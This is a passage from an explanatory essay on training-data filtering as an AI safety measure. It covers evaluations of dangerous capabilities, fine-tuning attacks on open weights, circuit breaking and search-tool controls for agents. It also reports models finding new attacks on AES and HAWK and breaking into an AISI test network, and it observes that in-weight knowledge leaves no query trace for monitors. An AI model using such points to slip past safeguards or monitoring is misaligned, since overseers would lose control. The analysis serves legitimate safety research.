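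Sometimes a more encouraging prompt is enough to reveal an ability that a model seemed to lack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher asked Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's strongest models, to improve the best attacks on simplified versions of AES, a widely used encryption method. In the first runs the model gave up, writing that people had studied AES too thoroughly for anything to be left to find. The researcher replied, in effect, that it was capable of real research and should stop looking for easy results. Within days it had found an attack on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. An evaluator who stopped after the first runs would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do this.

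A developer can still defend a narrower claim, for instance that no attack of a certain kind, using a stated amount of data and computation, raised the score above a certain level. Such a claim is useful for a closed model, where the company controls what users can try. If the weights are public, the claim indicates that an attack of that kind would need more data or computation than the developer tested, but the developer cannot control who has those resources.

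WMDP tests whether a model knows certain facts. As O'Brien and colleagues note, a model might also need to interpret images or use tools to help someone cause harm. A low score supports an argument from inability only if the harm is impossible, or much harder, without the tested facts.

In 2025, two leading developers stopped relying on their models being unable to help cause biological harm. Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI classed GPT-5's reasoning model as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies then relied on safeguards, which suppress hazardous knowledge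 without removing it.

### What developers say they filter

Many developers say they filter training data, but few explain how. Rathi and Radford report that most leading AI companies use basic data filtering as a safety measure, citing brief statements in documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. For example, in the GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's training and safety tests, OpenAI mentions "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks" and specifies that it reduces the amount of personal information.

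OpenAI was somewhat more specific about its 2025 open-weight model. According to the model card quoted by Fortune, the company reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, so it had already filtered the training data of at least one model whose weights it never meant to release. The quoted passage gives no error rates or before-and-after scores. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether the filters work as well as the strong one in *Deep Ignorance* or barely work at all. A researcher interviewed by Fortune attributed such secrecy to competition and to companies' fear of copyright claims over their training data.

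The most detailed account of training-data filtering from a large company is still by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They plot how much useful knowledge the model loses as the filter becomes stricter, but they describe an experiment, not a commercial model. Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" and explored confining hazardous knowledge to removable weights instead.

Statements from 2026 about the most dangerous capabilities emphasize measures other than keeping knowledge out of the model. When OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached Critical, its highest risk level for cybersecurity, it scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls. These defences are designed for a model behind an interface and would offer little protection if the weights became public.

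A company may have a good reason to keep its list of forbidden terms private, since the list could help someone collect the deleted material. That reason does not apply to the share of documents deleted, the filter's measured error rates or the results of fine-tuning attacks. O'Brien and colleagues published all of these for hazardous biology without releasing the deleted text.

### What legitimate users lose

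Filtering withholds knowledge from all of a model's users, including those who need it to develop vaccines or track outbreaks. Chen and colleagues found that the main drawback of an overly strict filter was lower performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering out medical content had no visible effect on subjects less closely related to medicine than biology is.

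A filter that deletes only explicit descriptions of weapons leaves the general science from which a capable model can work out much of the rest. Deleting that science as well, to hinder a very small number of people, makes the model a poor assistant for thousands of biologists. The choice may be harder for developers than experiments so far suggest, because those experiments used small models that did little with the science they retained.

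The trade-off is milder when few people need the material. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system might deceive its developers or sabotage their work, because a model could learn these strategies through out-of-context reasoning. The loss would affect some AI safety researchers but not most customers.

Legitimate users could still get the withheld material when they need it, through the restricted database that O'Brien and colleagues propose for trusted users. The company could record every use and withdraw access at any time, and someone who stole only the model's weights would not get the database.

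But research may require more than reading a few documents on demand. An expert notices that a new result is odd by drawing on thousands of remembered findings, and a model that sees only what a search returns may miss it. The company could instead train a copy of the filtered model on the deleted text, or use removable weights and leave them in place for approved scientists. Either would probably teach the model the subject more thoroughly, but would also create weights worth stealing. All these arrangements depend on checking who the users are, and none suits publicly released weights, because anyone can attach a database to them.

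### An agent that searches the web

A filtered model can still use text it is given, which makes the database useful to scientists but makes filtering weak protection for an agent with a search tool. Removing knowledge from the weights does not stop the agent from looking it up, so the developer also needs suppression that works while the agent is running. The developer can block certain pages, screen what the tool returns, or train the model to refuse hazardous tasks regardless of what it has read. Circuit breaking is another option, but fine-tuning defeats it, so the developer can rely on it only while the weights stay private.

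The argument that users could search for the information themselves is weaker now that agents do more than retrieve facts. Claude Mythos Preview began its cryptography work with an extensive review of the published literature, and the researcher supervising it was not an expert in the relevant branch.

Filtering the training data may still be worthwhile when the company can reliably police what an agent reads and does, because it could make monitoring easier even if it prevented nothing by itself. A model that lacks a hazardous fact has to send a query to look it up, and the company can log and block that query. If the model can instead recall the fact from its weights, it leaves no trace until it writes the fact down, which it may never do in plain words. No experiment has measured how much filtering helps with monitoring.

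### Systems that do original research

Filtering training data cannot remove knowledge that nobody has discovered yet. By 2026, AI systems were making new discoveries in at least two fields where the results could be misused.

The clearest example is Anthropic's work on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would provide a way to attack HAWK, but nobody had determined whether its lattice contained one that could be found efficiently. Mythos Preview found one and turned it into an attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

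The expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real data. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. The researcher mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

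The other example is a hacking test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

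Results on real products support the same conclusion but are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, includes a search for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category. A flaw that nobody knows about can't appear in any training document. OpenAI's definition of its Critical level reflects this, since it depends on whether a model can find and exploit such flaws, or carry out novel attacks, without human help.

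Suppressing or removing particular facts is not enough in this setting. The developer also has to control what the system does with its general ability, by limiting its tools, checking its work and refusing dangerous projects. This is a broad form of suppression, and if the weights leak, it is exposed to the same attacks as other forms.

These results do not show that a system could rediscover a subject its developer had filtered out. Mythos Preview had learned modern mathematics and could read the relevant papers. A system without either would have to work out the background itself before making a similar discovery. A direct test would be to remove a field from a strong model's training data and search results, then ask it to solve problems from that field. Nobody has published such a test. The closest evidence comes from talkie, which tried to program without any knowledge of computers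 and got little further than changing a sign. However, talkie is far weaker than the models that found the new attacks.

Rediscovery is easier than discovery in one respect, because people already know it is possible. The first runs on AES failed because the model proceeded as if there were nothing to find. Someone trying to recover filtered knowledge can tell the system that a solution exists, and perhaps roughly what it looks like.

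### Reasoning, experiments and practical skill

How well filtering works against a capable researcher depends on how long it takes to check a guess. Suppose that reasoning narrows a question to 1,000 equally plausible answers. Checking them one at a time takes about 500 attempts on average. The search takes about eight hours if a computer can check each answer in a minute, but almost ten years if each check requires a week in a laboratory. This hypothetical example shows why a system that excels at reasoning can still be stuck without experimental results.

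Feedback comes quickly in cryptography and hacking. The HAWK attack runs on a computer, so the model could test its own work, and a hacking agent gets immediate feedback on whether it has broken into a system. Filtering here adds at most some delay and expense, and the expense is falling. The median cost of breaking into the AISI network was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer would also have to remove a great deal of ordinary computer science to eliminate the material a model could start from.

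Checking a result can be slow even in mathematics. The attack on AES needs far too much data to run in practice. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Someone who wanted to misuse an unverified result like this would need either the expertise to check it or the willingness to act on a guess.

Much biological knowledge would be slow to rediscover. People often learned how a particular organism behaves under particular conditions only by experiment, because general principles leave many possibilities open. If a filter removes such findings, a system that reasons well can propose candidates but cannot tell which is right without new measurements. Filtering should therefore stay effective longer for experimental findings than for anything a system can derive and test on a computer. Better simulations would weaken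 this protection, as would laboratories that let an AI system order experiments directly. The protection also disappears if the system can look up the published findings, so a developer who relies on filtering must also control the search tool.

People learn much of practical skill, such as how to get a delicate procedure to work, by practice, and they write down little of it. A filter therefore has little of this skill to remove, and the difficulty of learning it obstructs an attacker whether or not the developer filters. A model might still speed up the learning by answering questions while somebody works, but that help would come largely from general knowledge of laboratory methods, which a developer could not remove without making the model useless to most biologists.
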